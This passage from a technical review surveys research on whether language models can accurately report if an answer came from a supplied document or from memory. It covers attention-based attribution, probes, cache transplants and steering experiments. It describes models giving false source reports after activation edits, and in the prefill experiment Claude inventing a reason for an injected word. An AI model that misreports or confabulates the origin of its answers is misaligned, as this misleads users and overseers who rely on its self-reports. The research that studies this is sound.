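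An attention weight on a position also doesn't show which text the information there came from. By the upper layers, the vector at "Tokyo" contains information from many other words, so a head that attends to it may be picking up information from the previous sentence. And because a weight describes only the run that took place, it can't show whether a duplicate passage would have been enough to produce the same output.

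Weights can still help predict influence if researchers first calibrate them against removals. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learned a coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each. For a new answer, they multiplied each head's weights by its coefficient and added the results. These scores predicted the effects of removals about as well as methods that perform many removals for each new answer. A plain average over all heads was much less reliable. When a model gave the distance of a player's shortest field goal, the average put the highest score on a seemingly arbitrary word, while the learned scores highlighted the relevant distances.

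The model cannot use this method when it writes a source report because it has no access to the weights from its original run. Some software never stores the full set of weights during that run, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues had to recompute them in those cases.

### When the context and the weights disagree

To separate copying from recall, researchers usually give a model a false statement about a fact it knows. Early work described two kinds of heads that compete to determine the answer. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) identified these "context heads" and "memory heads" in the 2019 model GPT-2 XL. In one experiment, the context contained both a true and a false statement, and the model chose the answer that agreed with its weights 97.6% of the time, but it copied this answer from the true statement instead of recalling it. If a model did the same with the document about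 Paris, an accurate report of how it got the answer would name the document, even though removing the document might barely change the output.

In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) studied ATLAS, an older system that searches for documents and answers from them. When both the context and what it had learned in training could supply an answer, ATLAS relied more on the context. They asked it for the capital of Sweden and supplied a sentence saying that Milan became well known in Sweden. It answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.98, even though the sentence doesn't say that Milan is the capital. When they removed "in Sweden" from the sentence, it answered "Stockholm" with a probability of 0.67. Their experiments suggest that the system first determines whether the context is relevant and,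 if it is, prepares the content for copying.

More recent work confirms that attention heads specialise to some degree. In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) compared how much each head contributed when three models answered from a false document and when they answered from memory. They labelled the 100 heads that contributed relatively most to answers from the document as in-context heads, and the 100 that contributed relatively most to answers from memory as parametric heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 heads of the relevant kind reduced the rate of correct answers by 14–64%, depending on the setting. Removing 20 in-context heads reduced it about as much as removing 100 heads chosen by attention weight.

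Kahardipraja and colleagues also used some of these heads to control the output. When they planted the title of a famous poem in a biography and increased the retrieval heads' weights on it, the models copied the title with a recall of 87–97%, compared with 4–16% for random heads. They also took the outputs of parametric heads from a statement about one person and inserted them into a question about someone else. The models gave the first person's details with a recall of 35–44%, compared with 7–13% for random heads.

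However, the division is not clean. Removing in-context heads also harmed answers from memory, probably because some of these heads process the question. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) show in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that a head's role can even reverse. In the small model Gemma-2b, they found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context's answer when the context was a single false sentence. When they replaced the sentence with a coherent paragraph making the same false claim, removing two of these heads lowered the probability instead. For one of the two, removal had raised the probability by 0.13 with the sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. A trace that recorded only which heads were active would therefore be ambiguous about whether an answer came from the context or from memory.

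Whether a model answers from memory or from the context also depends on details that seem unimportant. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on false statements such as a wrong capital for a country. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, adding about 128 tokens of unrelated prose between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the context from 29% to 93%. The same filler had the reverse effect in many other models. A model that relied on a general belief, such as "I follow documents", to report the source of its answer would therefore often be wrong.

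Fouilhé and colleagues also looked for where in the network one answer begins to score higher than the other. They applied the model's final word-scoring step to the vectors after each layer, a technique called the logit lens. In every family of models they tested, the memorised and contextual answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. A trace that depends on this separation would appear only in the upper layers of the cache.

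The contest between stored knowledge and the input can begin much earlier than this. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) studied models that accept both text and images. When such a model recalls a fact about a person or building, the feed-forward networks in its early and middle layers add stored knowledge to the vectors at the name. A document that contradicts this knowledge can suppress the recall. When the researchers blocked attention from the name to the document, the models shifted strongly toward the memorised answer. When they kept the block but restored the feed-forward outputs from the unblocked run, most of the shift disappeared. So attention to the document had worked mainly by reducing recall.

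When the models were given a picture instead of a name, they took more layers to identify the subject, and the suppression came too late. Asked about a building's country, Gemma-3-12B gave the memorised answer 2% of the time when it had the building's name and 83% of the time when it had a photograph. The gap was small or absent in the larger Gemma-3-27B.

Suppression can make it harder for a model to later compare its answer with what it would otherwise have said. If the document about Tokyo prevents the model from fully recalling "Paris", the cache may contain little information about that answer. The model would then have to recall "Paris" when the user asks, with the same document still in its context.

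## Reading the source of an answer from internal activations

Disabling attention heads shows what a model needs in order to copy or recall a word, but not whether its activations still distinguish a copied word from a recalled one after it has answered. To test this, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations, without changing the model.

### How a probe works

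Suppose a researcher has thousands of answers and knows whether each came from the context or from memory. For each answer, the researcher records h, the residual stream at a chosen position and layer. A linear probe turns h into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The product w · h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for one class and close to 0 for the other.

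In the earlier example of a head that reads passages A and B, the output was (1, 0.8) when the head drew mainly on A and (1, −0.8) when it drew mainly on B. A probe with w = (0, 2) and b = 0 gives "mainly A" a probability of 0.83 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. These probabilities measure the probe's confidence, not the share of the content that came from A, which was 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

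The researcher then tests the probe on new examples, preferably from different articles, because a probe can learn to recognise topics. The researcher should also train a second classifier to do the same task from the text alone, to show how much of the score depends on the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a flexible probe can also score well by exploiting noise. A low score is hard to interpret too, because a linear probe can miss information that is there. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes grammatical structure that a nonlinear probe recovered more accurately than linear ones.

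### Labels without a conflict

The difficult part is knowing where the training answers came from. Earlier researchers got their labels from cases where a false statement conflicted with the model's own knowledge. Brink and colleagues object that a probe trained this way may learn how the model resolves conflicts instead of which source it used.

Labels based on conflicts between a document and what the model learned in training also vary with the set-up. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two earlier studies. Models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time in one study and adopted the document's answer about 96% of the time in the other.

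Brink and colleagues avoided conflicts by leaving the model only one source. They took passages from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini choose up to three names in each. They tested whether the model under study could supply each name without seeing it. First they asked a direct question, such as who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham. They also put the question into an invented dialogue, and in a third test they gave the model the passage up to the name. If the model produced "Henry III" in any of the three tests, they counted the name as known.

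For a known name, GPT-4o-mini deleted every mention of it from the passage and added an unfinished sentence of the form "The [description] is called ...", which the tested model could complete only from memory. For an unknown name, GPT-4o-mini kept the name and deleted a different one, so that a deletion would not reveal the example's class. The tested model then had to take the answer from the passage.

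This produced between 24,000 and 28,000 examples for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Brink and colleagues trained on 64% of them, used 16% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 20%. No article appeared in both the training and test sets. They measured success with macro-F1, which gives both classes equal weight. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Probe | First generated token | Last token of the name |
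|---|---|---|
| Linear, final layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Linear, weighted mix of layers | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Nonlinear, weighted mix of layers | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65–0.67. Known names tend to be more famous than unknown ones, so the passages about them are worded differently. For example, "born in" is more common around unknown names. Wording therefore explains part of the probes' success, but the activations add much more information.

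The middle layers were the most useful. At the last token of the name, the linear probe gave the most weight to layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Mistral and layer 18 of 28 in Qwen. At the first generated token, it gave the most weight to layer 16 in Llama, 19 in Mistral and 21 in Qwen. If a signal is present at layer 14 of Llama, later positions could use it in the remaining 18 layers.

The higher scores at the last token are less impressive than they look because the model has by then received the name as input, so an attention head can search the passage for the same name, which is a form of re-reading. Brink and colleagues suggest that the probe relies more on the particular name at this position.

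### What the controls rule out

The probes also worked on data they had not been trained on. Brink and colleagues tested the linear probe on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages, after removing the questions the model could answer without the passage. It scored 0.918–0.996. It scored 0.955–0.996 on WebQuestions, where the model gets no passage and has to answer from memory. But the correct label was always "context" for SQuAD and always "memory" for WebQuestions, so a probe that detected only whether a passage was present would have labeled both sets correctly.

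On a test of conflicting statements that included both labels, the linear probe scored 0.77–0.81, compared with 0.64–0.76 for an earlier probe trained on conflicts. The linear probe's score varied by subject and, in Mistral, fell to 0.37 on facts about companies and their products, which were almost absent from its training examples.

Brink and colleagues then paired questions the model could answer from memory with random, unrelated paragraphs. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory, so it does more than detect whether a paragraph is present. When the model knew the answer and the paragraph also stated it, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as coming from context, so it also does more than detect whether the model knows the fact.

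We would expect both results even if the probe only detected whether the passage states the answer. A third test partly addressed this by placing the words of the correct answer in an otherwise unrelated paragraph. In Llama, the only model with reported results for this test, the linear probe's accuracy fell to 0.724 and the nonlinear probe's to 0.541, close to chance. The nonlinear probe had done slightly better on the original test, so some of its advantage probably came from detecting repeated names. The linear probe also depends on repetition, but less than the nonlinear probe does.

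The decoy test assumes that the model recalled the answer and ignored the decoy, but Brink and colleagues did not check that every paragraph was irrelevant. A name in an unrelated sentence can affect what a model writes, as the "Milan" answer about Sweden's capital showed, so some of the probe's predictions that were counted as errors may be correct.

A removal test would often give a different result for the 87.1%, because the model had answered these questions correctly without the paragraph. The model may have copied an answer it could have recalled, or the probe may detect whether the paragraph supports the answer rather than whether the model used it. The training examples cannot separate these explanations, because each gave the model only one available source, which it had to use. Researchers would need cases where the paragraph states the answer but the model demonstrably did not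 use it.

### Mismatched sources and wrong answers

Brink and colleagues also examined whether answers were wrong more often when the probe's reading did not match the source the model needed. When the model knew the fact and was given an irrelevant paragraph, errors were up to about 70% more common if the probe read "context". When the model did not know the fact and was given the right paragraph, errors were about 30% more common if the probe read "memory". These are relative increases, so if 20 in 100 answers were wrong when the reading matched, a 70% increase would make it 34 in 100.

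The first figure is some evidence that the probe responds to what the model did with the passage, since an irrelevant paragraph does not support the right answer. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier research in which irrelevant text made models disregard an answer they knew in over 60% of cases. But the probe may be responding to repetition, as the probes did in the decoy test, because a wrong name copied from the paragraph also repeats a word in it.

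The link does not show that using the wrong source caused the errors, because a hard question could produce both an unusual reading and a wrong answer. Many answers from the expected source were also wrong. The method is also limited as a practical monitor because each model needs its own probe, and it works poorly when the answer is not a clear name.

### Differences between groups of runs

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, study a harder case, in which the model may already know the passage. They run the model with and without the passage, subtract one run's activations at the last position from the other's, and reduce the difference in each layer to one number. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data.

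The measure of success is AUC, the probability that the method gives a randomly chosen passage from the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen passage from outside it, where chance is 0.5. Across nine models, the AUC was 0.71–0.95, while methods that used only the probability of the passage's text reached 0.55–0.60. Almost all the useful information was in the activations, since adding measurements of the model's output changed the AUC by less than 0.01 on average.

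An AUC of 0.95 means that two groups of passages produce different activations. It does not measure how often the model answered from memory. Yu and colleagues state that the result also does not show whether any single answer came from context or memory. A model can read a familiar passage from the context, and a new passage can resemble something in the training data and prompt recall.

The grouping of the passages is also uncertain. The "training" passages come from versions of Wikipedia before March 2017, and the others from after February 2018. The models date from 2024 and could have trained on both, so the classifier may partly be separating older material from newer. Matching passages by topic changed the results by at most 0.06, but passages on the same topic can still differ in age. On another benchmark, MIMIR, the AUC was 0.48–0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how MIMIR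 divides its texts, but chance-level results would also be expected if the classifier had succeeded elsewhere because of differences between the texts.

To test for a causal role, the researchers added noise to blocks of layers. Noise in late layers of Llama lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.021, and noise in the early layers of the three models tested lowered it by 0.26–0.41. The experiment indicates which layers carry or preserve the difference, but not whether the model uses it, because the researchers measured the classifier's performance and not the model's output.

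### Information the model does not use

The probe with w = (0, 2) shows how a property can be readable from the activations but useless to the model. Suppose every later part of the model multiplies the second number by zero. The probe still separates A from B perfectly, but the difference can't affect anything the model writes afterwards. A probe has its own weights, which researchers fit to thousands of labelled examples, and the model may have no component that computes the same thing.

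Real models contain information they fail to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer still recovered the correct value with 0.739 accuracy. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reviews similar findings, including activations that indicate an error while the model states the wrong answer. Similarly, a model's activations could show that it copied "Tokyo" from its input even when it reports that it answered from memory.

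The features a probe relies on may also differ from those that affect the model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into smaller features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

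Probes can also miss information that affects a model's answer. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer positions, even though replacing the activations there changed the answer. At the final layer, probes could read the count from positions that no longer affected the answer. Tools that describe activations in words have a similar problem, because a plausible description may not predict what editing those activations will do.

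Brink and colleagues read activations without altering them, so their results do not establish that a model uses the signal to choose a source or to report one later. Afendulev and colleagues changed the model's source reports by altering a related signal, which is stronger evidence that the model uses such a signal.

### From two classes to many passages

A user who supplies ten documents usually wants to know which of them influenced the answer, but a probe that only distinguishes context from memory can't identify the document. High accuracy on those two classes also doesn't show that the activations contain this information. If the model marked every document token in the same way, a probe could distinguish copying from recall but could not identify which document the model had copied from.

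The labels are also harder to define. A probe can learn one direction that separates "context" from "memory" because those labels mean the same thing in every prompt, but "the third document" refers to different text each time. The probe for passages A and B works on new prompts only if the model always marks the first passage with 1 and the second with −1.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* criticises the work of Brink and colleagues for not separating sources within the context. Its experiments show why one label per passage may not be enough. Each question came with six passages, which several methods ranked by importance. For Qwen3-32B, the passage that TracLLM ranked first alone recovered 86% of the accuracy gained from all six, but removing it lost only 25% of that gain. So a probe trained to find passages that are enough on their own would learn different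 labels from one trained on the effect of removing each passage.

Some methods distinguish more than two sources but not individual passages. *TPA* (2025) divides the probability of each generated token among seven sources, including the question, the retrieved text, the model's earlier output and its feed-forward networks. This separates the question from the retrieved text, but treats all the retrieved text as one source.

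Using attention weights avoids the labelling problem because each weight already corresponds to a position in the text. *OmniTrace* (2026), which requires no training, averages the weights over all heads in the last third of the layers, then sums them for each source. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) uses a single head in the model Vicuna that attends cleanly to the words of the answer in the context. With either method, a head can still attend to text that has little effect on the output.

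The method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues comes much closer to a probe for individual passages. It learns a coefficient for each attention head by randomly removing parts of the input. The same coefficients apply to any passage, so the method needs no fixed label for "the third document". Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences. Each question in HotpotQA requires two of several supplied passages, and models answered better after Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the method's scores to discard the less important passages.

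These results show that a single run can contain enough information to estimate how much each passage mattered. But a model that later reports its sources could use only what remains in the residual stream, not the attention weights themselves. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) removed the most relevant sentence from the context and measured how each head's output changed. In Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the heads most closely tied to that sentence were mainly in the higher layers, which hints at where to look for information about sources.

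Single words can also influence a model's output. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, removed one word at a time from a model's context and measured the change in its prediction. In one case the most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Removing an earlier "and" lowered this to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely word, at 12.1%. When they plotted the effect of each removal, most words had little effect, but a few isolated ones had a large effect, including some far back in the text. A probe for the influence of single words would have to detect effects that are hard to predict from the words' meaning.

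## Whether a source report reads the record left while answering

A probe can detect a signal that has no effect on what the model writes. So to find out whether a source report depends on information in the cache, researchers have to change the cache and see whether the report changes. Afendulev and colleagues did this in October 2026. They let a model answer a question, altered part of its cache, and then asked where the answer had come from. Because the model had already written its answer, the edit could affect only the report.

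### Same words, different caches

The researchers began with 155 candidate facts of eight kinds, including 30 capitals, 26 chemical symbols and 22 authors. They gave each fact seven one-sentence documents: one that stated it, two that made a false claim of the same form, two that stated a fact about something else, and two neutral sentences. For the capital of France, the four types and the expected responses look like this:

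| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

All seven documents for a fact had the same number of tokens, so the question began at the same position in every run. The researchers could therefore copy cached keys and values between runs without shifting their positions.

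The researchers tested four models: OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. They instructed each model to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what the model knew, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge. The model then had to answer the source question with one word, "context" or "knowledge". The researchers took whichever word had the higher probability as the report. In at least 99.6% of cases, this was the same word the model wrote when left to answer freely.

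The analysis included only runs in which the unedited model gave the expected answer and the expected source report. In most conditions, 92–100% of runs qualified. The exception was OLMo-3-7B with an irrelevant document, at 81–82%, mainly because the model sometimes refused to answer. Because of this filter, every edit started from a known answer and report, but the results describe only runs in which the model had already reported as expected.

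### Changing the document after the answer

If a model re-reads the document when asked about the source, changing the document should change the report. The researchers took runs in which a model had read that the capital of France is Tokyo and had answered "Tokyo". They either deleted the document's entries from the cache or replaced them with those of the document about Canada, and left the entries for the question and answer unchanged. No report changed in any of the four models, which still reported "context" even though the document that mentioned Tokyo was gone. The models could quote the replacement document in every eligible run, so they had access to it.

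The reverse edit had no effect either. After a model had answered "Paris" from memory, the researchers swapped in a document stating that the capital of France is Paris. The model still reported "knowledge" every time.

These results are evidence against re-reading, but they would also fit a model that checks its answer against what it knows, because replacing the document changes neither the answer nor the model's knowledge. Qwen3-32B could even work backwards from its answer. When asked to repeat a document that the researchers had deleted, it reconstructed the text in 26% of cases.

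### Transplanting the question and answer

To separate these explanations, the researchers paired a run that had the document about Paris with a run that had the sentence about snow. The model answered "Paris" in both runs but reported "context" in one and "knowledge" in the other. The researchers then copied the cached keys and values for the question and answer from one run, the donor, into the other, the recipient. The recipient kept its own document, and its visible text did not change.

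Every eligible report then matched the donor's, in all four models and in both directions. A model given only a sentence about snow reported that "Paris" had come from the document, and a model that still had the document about Paris reported that the answer had come from its own knowledge. As a control, reinserting the recipient's own cache or using a donor with the same type of document changed no reports.

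The text and the fit between "Paris" and the model's knowledge both stayed the same, so neither can explain these changes. The report depended on the source trace, something the model had computed while it processed the question and answer.

The full method doesn't work for false answers, however, because it requires two runs with identical answers, and a run that answered "Tokyo" from the document has no partner that answered "Tokyo" from memory. For these answers, the researchers could transplant only the question's part of the cache. When the donor run had seen a neutral sentence, 90% of reports in OLMo-3-7B, 100% in Qwen3-8B and 68% in OLMo-3.1-32B changed to "knowledge". The changed reports attributed false answers, such as Tokyo being the capital of France, to the model's own knowledge, which a check against that knowledge should have prevented.

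In Qwen3-32B, only 26% of reports changed. The model may have relied partly on checking against its knowledge, or the unedited cache for "Tokyo" may have carried enough of the trace to leave the report unchanged. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that neither re-reading nor checking against knowledge is a complete explanation, but they allow that a model may combine several methods.

### Where the trace is

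Transplanting the question alone and transplanting the answer alone had unequal effects. The table gives the share of reports that changed, counting only cases where both runs had answered correctly.

| Part of the cache replaced | Other three models | OLMo-3.1-32B, to "knowledge" | OLMo-3.1-32B, to "context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 75–100% | 100% | 30% |
| Answer only | 0–3% | 59% | 0% |
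| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Most of the trace therefore comes before the answer. The "question" here includes every token between the document and the answer, so it includes the position where the model predicts the answer's first word, which would hold any trace of the copying. But the model may also have judged whether the document was relevant several tokens earlier, while it was still processing the question. Replacing the whole stretch does not distinguish between these possibilities.

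In OLMo-3.1-32B, neither part alone reliably produced a report of "context", but the two together always did, so the model seems to combine information from both.

Keys and values also contribute differently. In the two smaller models, replacing only the question's values changed the report from "knowledge" to "context" in 97–100% of runs, but from "context" to "knowledge" in at most 6%. Replacing only the keys never changed it to "knowledge", while replacing both did so in 93–100% of runs. The study does not explain why it is harder to change the report to "knowledge" than to "context".

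### Steering the report

A transplant replaces a great many numbers at once. To find out which of them matter, the researchers compared the cached values from runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one:

d = average over facts of (V with supporting document − V with irrelevant document)

V′ = V ± α · d

In the first line, V is the average value vector over the positions of the question, or of the answer, in one layer. Each layer has one direction d for the question and another for the answer. The second line is the edit, which adds d to the value vector at each position or subtracts it. The strength of the edit is α, and at α = 1 the shift is as large as the average difference between the two kinds of run.

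Suppose the average value is (1, 0.8) with a supporting document and (1, 0.2) with an irrelevant one. Then d is (0, 0.6), and adding it with α = 2 turns (1, 0.2) into (1, 1.4).

The researchers calculated the directions from some kinds of fact and tested them on others. In one split, they used directions calculated from facts about capitals, continents, languages and chemical symbols to steer reports about authors, painters, composers and inventors. The directions therefore had to represent something more general than a particular country or element.

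This worked in both steered models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B. At α = 3, steering reversed 98.9–100% of reports across all four types of document, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. In follow-up checks, models that had answered "Tokyo" and now attributed it to their own knowledge could still repeat their answer, quote the document and find "Tokyo" in it, so the edit had not simply scrambled the conversation.

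The size of the steering shift weakens this evidence. At α = 1, where the shift equals the natural difference, steering reversed between 0% and 43% of reports, depending on the model and the document. A shift three times as large may create a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Steering at that strength shows that these directions can control the report, but not that an unedited model relies on them.

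### Isolating part of the transplant

A further experiment avoided exaggerated shifts by using only values that had occurred in real runs. The researchers transplanted the donor's whole cache for the question and answer, then restored the recipient's original component along the fitted direction. They call this a clamp:

v_clamp = v_D − ⟨v_D, u⟩u + ⟨v_R, u⟩u

Here v_D is the donor's value vector, v_R is the recipient's, and u is the fitted direction scaled to a length of 1. The dot product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far a vector v extends along u. The clamp replaces the donor's component along u, which is supposed to carry the trace, with the recipient's, and leaves the rest of the donor's vector unchanged. For example, if u is (0, 1), v_D is (3, 5) and v_R is (1, 2), the clamp replaces the donor's 5 with the recipient's 2, which gives (3, 2).

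They also did the opposite, importing only that component from the donor. In this example the recipient's vector would become (1, 5).

They fitted directions for the keys as well. Instead of adding to a key, they rotated it so that its length stayed the same, because earlier attempts at adding had changed reports even with random directions. These are the shares of reports that changed:

| Edit to the recipient's cache | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
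|---|---|---|
| Full transplant | 100% | 100% |
| Full transplant, fitted components restored | 1.1% | 0% |
| Full transplant, comparison components restored | 100% | 94.7% |
| Fitted components transplanted alone | 97.9% | 100% |
| Comparison components transplanted alone | 0% | 2.6% |

For the comparison rows, the researchers chose other components that contained at least as much of the difference between the two runs in the pairs used for fitting. These had almost no effect on the report, so how much of the difference the fitted components contain does not alone explain their effect. In the test runs, the fitted components accounted for only 12–16% of the squared difference between the values and 25–36% of the squared difference between the keys. For these pairs of runs, then, a small part of the cache carries nearly all the information that determines the report.

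The reports still don't depend on a single switch in the model. The fitted directions differ between layers and between the question and the answer, and restoring the values alone left 50% of reports changed in OLMo-3-7B and 34% in Qwen3-8B. The experiments also didn't include a test of whether the models could still repeat the answer or read the document after the combined edits to keys and values.

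### The same direction can change the answer

The researchers made all these edits after the model had answered. In another test, they applied the same value directions while the model processed the question and wrote its answer. The document gave Tokyo as the answer, so the response showed which source the model had followed.

In a harder test, the instructions opposed the steering. When the instructions favoured the document, steering toward memory changed 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's from "Tokyo" to "Paris". When the instructions warned that the document might be wrong, steering toward the document changed 85% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 73% of Qwen3-8B's from "Paris" to "Tokyo". Steering in random directions moved 24% of OLMo-3-7B's answers toward the document, but otherwise changed at most 4% of answers. Up to 9% of the steered answers contained neither city.

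So some of the information behind the report also affects which source the model uses, rather than only labeling the answer afterward. These directions affect answers less than reports, though, and they are not always the most effective way to change answers. Adding a single direction to the residual stream at one layer worked better in Qwen3-8B, where it changed 76% and 98% of answers, but worse in OLMo-3-7B, where it changed 16% and 52%.

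### Evidence that was available and evidence that was used

The runs used to find the steering directions differ both in whether the model had evidence for its answer and in whether it used that evidence. The model presumably used the supporting document when it had one, but the irrelevant document gave it no evidence to use. A direction that separates these runs might therefore represent the availability of evidence, its use, or both.

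Even if altering the direction changes the answer, the direction may influence which source the model uses without recording that choice. For example, it might represent only "the document is relevant". A model instructed to use relevant documents would then answer from memory if the researchers subtracted that signal, and from the document if they made it strong enough.

A side effect of the transplants also points toward availability. Qwen3-8B received the question's cache from a run with an irrelevant document, then had to read out what its own document said. In 77% of cases it replied that the document did not mention the subject, although it did. The transplant had carried over a judgement about the document's contents, and that judgement alone could have produced the report of "knowledge".

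Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping the document the same and changing the instructions. With the document about Tokyo, one set of instructions told the model to trust the document and the other told it to favour its memory, so it answered "Tokyo" under one and "Paris" under the other. To remove the effect of the wording itself, they subtracted the difference that the same two instructions made with an irrelevant document:

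d = average of [(V Tokyo, trust − V Tokyo, doubt) − (V irrelevant, trust − V irrelevant, doubt)]

OLMo-3-7B gave the required answers and reports in all four conditions for only 48% of facts, and Qwen3-8B did so for only 78%. Applying the new direction to the answer's values at α = 3 changed 31–100% of "context" reports to "knowledge", but only 0–38% of "knowledge" reports to "context". Random directions changed no reports.

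The document was the same under both instructions, so this direction cannot represent only the presence of relevant text. But the answers differed, so the direction may partly encode whether the answer was "Tokyo" or "Paris", or whether the answer agreed with the document. As with the probes of Brink and colleagues, a decisive test would need a model that demonstrably ignored a document stating the answer.

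The difference matters for the runs with the document about Paris. The researchers had checked that each model could also answer correctly without the document, so a removal test would usually find no measurable influence. But the expected report is "context", and the filter discards any run that reports "knowledge". The required report would usually be false as a claim about influence, even if it closely follows the trace.

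### Longer passages and other conditions

The main experiments used conversations of fewer than 300 tokens. The researchers repeated the document edits and transplants with Wikipedia paragraphs adapted from the DynamicQA question set, again using only questions each model could answer from memory. After they removed or replaced a paragraph containing a false answer, 98.4–100% of reports remained "context". Transplanting the question and answer together made 97.2–100% of reports match the donor's. The pattern therefore extends beyond one-sentence documents, though no longer without exception.

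The study did not test steering on these paragraphs, or on the two larger models at all. Every experiment used a single wording of the source question with two permitted replies, and the Qwen models answered without their usual written reasoning. The study also did not measure how often source reports are correct when people use these models with ordinary search results, where several passages may overlap and the model may partly recall the answer.

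### Words put in a model's mouth

An earlier experiment by Lindsey also altered a model's past activations to change what it reported about its own output. It used a prefill, which is text that someone else writes into the model's reply as though the model had produced it. Lindsey showed Anthropic's model Claude a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He prefilled a random word as its answer, such as "bread" after a sentence about a crooked painting, and then asked whether Claude had meant to say that. Claude usually apologised and called the word an accident.

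Lindsey next added a vector for "bread" to the activations over the original sentence, before the inserted word. To make this vector, he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. With the vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as intentional and invented a reason. According to Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), the model claimed it had been thinking of a short story in which "bread" followed a line about a crooked painting.

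The test covered 50 random pairs of sentences and words, with injections at five strengths from 1 to 16. The matching vector reduced the rate of apologies within a limited range of layers, most strongly just past the model's midpoint. A vector for an unrelated word controlled for the effect of interference itself. Adding the matching vector only after the inserted word, during the question about whether the model had meant it, did not have a similar effect. The reduction was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models tested, and smaller in many of the others.

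So a model's answer about whether it intended a word can depend on its activations before that word, and altering those activations can make the answer false. The experiment does not show exactly what information the model uses. It could retrieve a stored prediction of its next word, or it could recompute what it would have said from the altered vectors over the sentence. Either method would make "bread" seem more likely. Lindsey describes these as the ends of a spectrum, since a model can attend to anything from the raw input to a nearly finished prediction.

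A model may also register a change in its cache without reporting it. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, a concept added earlier in the conversation survived only in the cache. The logit-lens probability of "yes, I detect it" came close to 100% around layers 58–62 of 64, but the last two or three layers sharply reduced it. Detection was about as good when the prompt wrongly stated that researchers had retrained the model's weights, so the model apparently could not identify what kind of change it was detecting.

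### A stored label or a later comparison

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), a follow-up to the prefill experiment, shows in more detail how a model uses an earlier state. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", where the model tends to settle on a topic before it writes its first word. They asked it to answer and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

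After the model had answered freely, the researchers replaced the cached keys and values over the user's request with those from a specific request, such as one to describe haggis. The model's answer no longer matched the topic stored in the cache, and in all eight subjects tested, it wrongly reported a prefill at one or more of the points where they changed the cache. They also ran the reverse test in five subjects where short prefills had led the model to report "prefilled" with a probability of 0.56–0.99. Replacing the cache so that the stored topic matched the prefill lowered this probability to 0.16 for chemical elements and below 0.01 for the other four.

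The replacement worked even when G. and Lindsey made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it. The cache therefore did not need to contain a finished label such as "I wrote this". They conclude that the model compares the stored topic with the text of the answer when it has to report. The model also has an internal signal of how surprising each incoming word is, but it does not seem to use that signal for this verdict. Transferring only the part of the change that lay along the surprise and uncertainty directions had no effect, while transferring the rest reproduced the full result.

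A source report could work the same way. The cache over the question might hold the answer the document offered, and the model might compare this with its own answer when a user asks about the source. One of the transplants by Afendulev and colleagues is evidence against this. They took models that had answered "Paris" beside a neutral sentence and gave them the question's cache from a run with the document about Tokyo. If the models were comparing "Tokyo" with "Paris", they should have found a mismatch and kept reporting "knowledge". Instead, 90–100% of reports changed to "context" in three of the models, and 49% did in OLMo-3.1-32B. In most of these runs, the models reported that their answer came from the document when no document had given it, which suggests that they were relying on a general sign that a relevant document was present or in use.

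## Predicting what the answer would be without a passage

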